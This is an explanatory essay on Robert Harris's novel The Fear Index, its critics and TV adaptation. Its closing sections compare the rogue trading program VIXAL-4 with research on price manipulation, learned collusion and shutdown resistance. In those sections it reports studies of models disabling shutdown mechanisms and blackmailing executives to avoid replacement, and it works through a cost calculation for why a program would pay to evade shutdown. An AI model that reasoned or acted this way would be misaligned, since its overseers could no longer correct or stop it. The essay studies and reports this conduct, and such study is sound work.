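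Crosthwaite welcomes the change in one respect, because it undermines the claim that markets are always rational, but he objects that it makes behaviour with historical causes look natural. If investors stampede because frightened animals do, there seems little point in asking who wrote the rules they trade under or who gains from the stampede. Harris's novel is open to this criticism, with its Darwin first edition and its hero, Hoffmann, who says that frightened people are always predictable. Hoffmann's theory is a little subtler, though. As Nitzan and Bichler report it, he thinks animals fear real threats while people fear symbols of threats, which anyone can multiply without limit, so one can still ask who creates these fears.

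The literary scholar Arne De Boever wrote a 2015 article about the novel, which Hansen says draws on the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi's idea of panic. He returned to the novel in *Finance Fictions*, a book on finance and realism. According to Fordham University Press's summary of the book, Tom Wolfe urged novelists in 1989 to work harder at capturing reality, but De Boever thinks the economy has since changed in kind and realism has to change with it. *De Te Fabula Narratur* (McClanahan, 2018) explains how Harris fits this argument. In McClanahan's account, De Boever holds that modern finance is psychotic because it makes people disavow the reality around them, so fiction about finance is most realistic when it comes close to psychosis.

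Orthofer thought the book stopped being realistic when Hoffmann's life collapsed. De Boever's principle supports the opposite view, that a man who can't tell whether he is being framed or going mad is a fair picture of living with markets nobody understands.

*Is the Stock Market a “Camp”?* (Tutt, 2018) summarises De Boever's general account of panic. De Boever argues that markets try to immunise themselves against risk, but these protections are now part of what fails, and the resulting crashes come from algorithmic systems rather than human decisions. On this account, nobody can predict such a panic or what it will produce. If that is right, VIXAL-4 shouldn't work, because Hoffmann's business depends on panic being predictable. The flash crash only partly supports De Boever. Automatic pauses helped drain the market of buyers, but a person had chosen the fixed rule for the big sale.

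De Boever also distinguishes the "big short", a bet on a fall after which someone can still pay the winner, from the "really big short", in which the market itself implodes. VIXAL-4's bet is of the first kind. Its options are worthless if no one is left to honour them, so the bet pays off only if the crash stops before the market implodes.

McClanahan objects that De Boever too readily accepts financiers' picture of finance as money making money, without factories or wages, when its profits still depend on people's work. A novel that describes how finance feels may therefore miss how it operates, and McClanahan suggests that people who have lost their homes know at least as much about it as novelists do. The objection applies only partly to *The Fear Index*. VIXAL-4 may be the ideal of a company without workers, but it still depends on contractors to install its cameras and on someone to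 deliver the book.

Fewer written responses to the novel come from outside literary and social studies. The Spectator's *Danger* (2011) used the novel to ask whether computer trading was a real threat, and pointed to Harris's note on the market meltdown. Commonweal's *Fear Factor* likewise said that the book's central conflict was not science fiction. Few, if any, citations by financial regulators or AI-safety researchers are documented, so there is little basis for saying that the novel influenced either field.

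### The film and the series

Harris was already adapting the novel into a screenplay when it was published. Bray, who thought Harris's script for *The Ghost Writer* was far better than the novel it was based on, suggested that readers might want to wait for the film. Paul Greengrass was to direct it for Fox, but it was never made.

A four-part television series began on Sky Atlantic on 10 February 2022, and all the episodes were available to stream the same day. The film website Frame Rated credits the scripts to Caroline Bartleet, Paul Andrew Williams and Matthew Billingsly, and the direction to David Caffrey. Josh Hartnett plays Hoffmann, with Leila Farzad as his wife, Arsher Ali as Quarry and Grégory Montel as Leclerc, and Budapest stands in for Geneva.

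The series follows the plot closely. The most visible change is that the risk officer, Rajamani in the novel, becomes a woman called Marieme, played by Aïssa Maïga. She dies in the lift shaft, as he does. Frame Rated's reviewer saw her as representing responsible business, in contrast to Ali's greedy chief executive. Ali told What to Watch that if his character were asked about the system, he would say "it flashes and makes us a lot of money".

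The series removes much of the mystery from the airline trade. Harris keeps readers guessing about the plane, whereas the series follows a suitcase from the check-in desk into the hold. Farnor (2022), in *UK TV review*, still found it a compelling question whether VIXAL-4 predicts disasters or somehow causes them, but by then it is mainly a question for the characters rather than viewers.

The market crash also seems to have a simpler cause on screen. According to What to Watch's episode guide, VIXAL has gone beyond its programming limits and "is crashing the financial markets", while in the novel it may only join a fall already under way. It is less clear whether the series keeps the date of the crash. Frame Rated's reviewer writes that VIXAL is at least implied to be responsible for the flash crash, and dates it to 7 May 2010, a day late. But the remark comes in a sentence about the film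 Greengrass might have made, so it is weak evidence for when the series is set.

VIXAL's part in Hoffmann's breakdown is prominent in the last episode. He tries to shut the system down, but it keeps rebooting. Then, in the warehouse, he finds that it has been collecting footage of him and exploiting his fears, roughly as it exploits fear in the market. Hartnett described VIXAL as growing more sentient and more dangerous as it learns, which is more than the novel establishes. He also saw a danger in the people behind such technology, saying that "a lot of scientists and tech guys are uncontrollable" and that the rest of us are at their mercy.

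At the end of the series, Hoffmann sets fire to the machines and is left fighting for his life in hospital. According to the episode guide, it "looks like" VIXAL may have found a way to survive. In the book VIXAL clearly survives, because the fund goes on trading and Quarry knows it.

Critics gave the series lukewarm or negative reviews. Frame Rated's reviewer was the harshest, calling it faithful to the plot but "not nearly as intelligent as the novel", and said it treated the novel's more cerebral side only superficially. VIXAL is supposed to maximise profit, and the series never properly explains why it pursues some of its schemes. VIXAL attempts one killing in an absurdly elaborate way, although another scene shows that it has a much easier method. The novel has some of the same problems. Farnor liked Hartnett and found the series entertaining, but thought the script explored its moral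 dilemmas in less depth than *Billions*, an American drama about hedge funds. The Independent's reviewer, writing about the first episode, thought the story was more reliable on paper than on screen.

Part of the explanation may be that so many of the novel's ideas appear in Hoffmann's sales talk and his thoughts. The Independent's critic doubted that any actor could convey a troubled mind as well as a novel can, and admired Harris's ability to explain complicated things without talking down to the reader. Adding more finance to the scripts might not have helped, since Farnor already found the opening slow and full of jargon.

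Frame Rated's reviewer also mocked the idea that destroying the servers would permanently stop the software, joking that most rogue AIs copy themselves to the cloud early in their careers. Hoffmann makes the same assumption in Harris's novel, but he turns out to be wrong.

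## Trading algorithms and self-preserving AI since the novel

VIXAL-4 makes money by tracking fearful language, has a reason to cause the crash it bets on, and survives an attempt to destroy it. Economists, regulators and AI researchers have since studied real programs that do, or might do, similar things. They were not writing about Harris's novel, so this section only compares their work with it.

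### Trading on fear in text

The idea of forecasting prices from the tone of text predates the novel. Wagner and Metzler's *When the crowd speaks* cites Paul Tetlock's 2007 finding that pessimistic news in the Wall Street Journal predicted falling share prices and heavier trading.

Zhi Da, Joseph Engelberg and Pengjie Gao came closer to Hoffmann's method in *The Sum of All FEARS* (2015). They built a daily index from how often Americans searched Google for words such as "recession" and "bankruptcy", choosing the terms that had moved most strongly against the market in the past. When the index jumped, share prices fell the same day but tended to recover over the next few days. Volatility also rose briefly, and investors moved money from share funds into bond funds. Because prices tend to recover, a program like VIXAL-4 can make more by buying from frightened people than by shorting alongside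 them if prices have already fallen by the time the searches jump.

The false Associated Press tweet of 23 April 2013, which Hansen compared with the Vista Airways trade, showed how quickly a single message could move the market. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the tweet followed phishing attempts on the agency's network. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the report of explosions at the White House appeared at 1:08 p.m. in New York, and the Dow fell 1% in about two minutes but had fully recovered by 1:18 p.m. The fall wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*.

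People in the industry were less sure than Hansen that algorithms had read the tweet. Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading told reporters that programs may have sold in response to the tweet itself. Others thought that people read it and briefly stopped buying, and that programs then sold because the buyers had gone. Either would explain a two-minute fall, and firms keep their algorithms secret, so it is hard to prove which happened. Irene Aldridge, a consultant to hedge funds, said many systems just counted positive and negative words without any filter. That method is cruder than anything Hoffmann describes. A program that sold on the tweet and was slow to buy back would have lost money.

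Software has become much better at reading text since the novel. Wagner and Metzler, European Central Bank economists whose paper gives their own views and not the bank's, collected 8.49 million Reddit posts from investing, cryptocurrency and economics forums, dated January 2015 to April 2026. They had ChatGPT-5.1 label each post positive, negative or neutral. An older model trained on financial text had labeled too many posts neutral because it missed slang and irony. After they removed off-topic posts and uncertain labels, about 4.16 million posts remained.

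Each post has a weight of ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments), where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. A post with a score of 100 and 50 comments weighs about 8.5. One with a score of 10,000 and 5,000 comments weighs about 17.7, so a viral post counts for more without dominating the total. Each day, the economists add up the weights of the positive and negative posts separately, then measure how many standard deviations each total is above or below its average over the past 365 days. The index is the positive figure minus the negative one. If positive posts are at their usual level and negative posts are two standard deviations above theirs, the index is −2.

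Reuters' *ECB economists turn to Reddit and AI to read investors’ mood* (2026) presented the index as a way for policymakers to learn how small investors feel sooner than they could from surveys. The index also has some power to predict prices. After Wagner and Metzler allowed for the previous week's prices, mood and volatility, a one-point rise went with an S&P 500 about 0.02 standard deviations higher the next day. If a standard deviation were, for illustration, 5% of the S&P 500's value, the effect would be about 0.1%. The effect was 3.4 times as large while the market was falling from a peak to a trough as at other times. This gives some support to Hoffmann's claim that people are most predictable when they are frightened.

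The finding is harder to trade on than it sounds, because nobody can identify a trough until prices have risen again. VIXAL-4 would have to decide while prices were still falling whether the fall was nearly over. The economists also found no effect on total trading volume, which weakens the idea that gloomy posts lead to sales. The result for a group of AI-related shares was not statistically significant.

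The economists also asked the model to name the emotion in each post, on a scale from panicked to euphoric. When the model labelled the same posts again, its emotion labels changed more than its positive and negative ones, and the economists advise caution in using them. In the novel, Hoffmann's team found fear fairly easy to separate from other emotions, but on Reddit, at least, this seems to be harder than telling a good mood from a bad one.

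### Making money from a crash

Anyone who held put options and knew the false tweet was coming could have profited from it. VIXAL-4's unhedged bets give it a similar incentive to make prices fall. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that real trading models might learn "that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely.

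A trading model could learn to manipulate prices without being programmed to, simply by trying out different trades and repeating the profitable ones. It might happen to sell a lot of shares while holding put options on them, causing the price to drop, and gain more on the options than it lost on the sales. It would then do a little more of the same next time. Eventually it would learn to push prices down, while its managers saw only a run of good results.

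The warning was about the future, though. In April 2025 the Bank of England said that autonomous trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production". Trading firms and hedge funds were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with very little human involvement, but the models in use ran largely under fixed rules with a person involved. One obstacle was a shortage of good data, since a model may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it trained on. Crashes are rare, so a model trained only on past prices would have few examples of them. A survey of firms across British finance, not just trading, found that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

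Simulations offer better evidence that trading programs can learn harmful behaviour that nobody taught them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji set up an artificial market in which a few programs have information about an asset's value that the other traders lack. Each program uses reinforcement learning, trying different order sizes and increasingly choosing those that earned the most. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

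If the programs compete, each trades heavily on what it knows, the price soon reflects that information, and profits are low. If they all trade less, as a cartel would, the price reveals less of their information and they earn more. The economists score the programs' profits on a scale from 0, the profit under competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. For example, if competing programs would earn $100 each and members of a cartel $200 each, a profit of $170 would score 0.7. The programs learned to keep their profits above the competitive level.

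The programs came to collude in two ways, which the economists called artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. The first occurred when there was little random trading in the market, so an unusual price meant that another program had probably traded too aggressively. All of the programs then traded aggressively for a while, which cost them all money and made holding back the better choice. The second occurred when there was a lot of random trading. A program that lost money by chance on a large order would wrongly learn to avoid large orders and rarely try one again. When enough programs made this error, they all traded cautiously, and the outcome looked like a cartel even though none of them was enforcing it.

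These programs were much simpler than VIXAL-4, and they made prices less informative without causing a crash. But they show that one can't rule out collusion just because nobody intended it.

Regulators have mostly concentrated on herding. If fifty funds use similar models that sell when prices fall 3%, a 3% fall triggers fifty large sales at once, which push prices down much further. None of the funds intended this, and most of them lose money. VIXAL-4, by contrast, is a single program that profits from the fall, so a rule that made funds use more varied models would reduce herding but do little about VIXAL-4. To catch it, a regulator would have to compare what a firm was betting on with how it traded.

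In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare financial firms for market shocks that automated systems might trigger, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait and see" approach.

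The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April. It said it was already using simulations to study herding that could make a sell-off worse (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Its Financial Policy Committee thought that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

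Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave more detail in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said the Bank was running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden was concerned that agents might all respond to the same trigger, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. This drift is the closest parallel to the novel, although a simulation of herding would not necessarily reveal a VIXAL-4. To do so, the designers would have to give one agent a large bet on falling prices and let it discover that it could make them fall.

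Breeden also asked, as a question for research rather than a plan, whether markets needed something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The idea has some support from the flash crash, when a five-second pause helped. A market-wide halt would work against both herding and a single destructive program, and regulators could use it before they knew which was the cause. But it would also block everyone else's trades, and a program like VIXAL-4 would still be running when the market reopened.

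The other familiar safeguard is to have a person approve the program's actions. Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on this for every action an agent takes. Hoffmann's one-word email approving the Procter & Gamble trade suggests that human approval can also become a formality.

### Resisting shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay running, because it can't pursue the goal after someone turns it off. That would give a program like VIXAL-4 a reason to equip a spare data centre, even if it didn't fear death and wasn't conscious. Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, it would serve that goal by resisting being turned off, trying to copy itself to other machines and trying to acquire resources.

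Suppose a trading program estimates that it will earn $1 million a day for the next 100 days if it keeps running, and that there is a 20% chance its owners will shut it down tomorrow. A shutdown would cost it roughly $100 million, so removing the risk is worth about $20 million. If renting a second warehouse would remove the risk for $1 million, the program should rent one, unless its goal includes a reason not to.

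A system will resist being turned off only if it can plan ahead, predict that people might turn it off and do something about it. The program that sold E-minis in 2010 could do none of these things. Resistance also depends on the system's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that a plan is equally likely to gain its owner $10 or lose $10, and the owner knows which. Going ahead regardless gains nothing on average, while letting the owner stop a losing plan gains $5. VIXAL-4, at least as Hoffmann describes it, has no such uncertainty. Its goal is to make money, and Hoffmann's wish to stop it is no evidence that it is wrong about how to do that.

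In 2025 researchers began to measure how real models behave when they face shutdown. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a simple task and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The study eventually covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so even when explicitly told not to interfere, in the worst case 97% of the time.

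Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had objected that the models in Palisade's early tests might simply have been confused about whether finishing the task or allowing a shutdown took priority. When they made it clear that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade's larger set of trials also found that the wording mattered a lot, but confusion alone can't easily explain the 97% figure. A model that disables its off switch to finish its work is doing what Omohundro predicted, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

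The other well-known test involved blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room, and most of the models cancelled the call for help at least some of the time. Of all these experiments, this scenario most closely resembles Rajamani's death in the lift shaft.

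The scenarios can be criticised as contrived. The researchers conceded that they had left the models few other options and had placed the affair and the threat of replacement close together. The models could often guess that they were in a test, but this seems to have made them behave better. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is fairly good evidence that suspecting a test did not cause the blackmail, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour. Breeden raised the same problem for regulators, who may have to judge models that act differently when tested.

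The rates are out of date, since the models are from 2025 and their makers have released several generations since. The tests were also short, and the researchers supplied the means of resisting. VIXAL-4 had to find money, a building and computers and keep them secret from its owners, a much harder task than sending one threatening email.

Hoffmann's fire fails because it destroys only the machines he knows about. With a switch that stopped every copy at once, nobody would have to search for warehouses, but the switch would work only if every copy ran on computers the owners controlled. This would be hard to guarantee for a program like VIXAL-4, which needs the internet to read the news and could rent anything in Hoffmann's name. Someone would also have to notice the problem and give the order, and during an event like the flash crash they might have only a few minutes.
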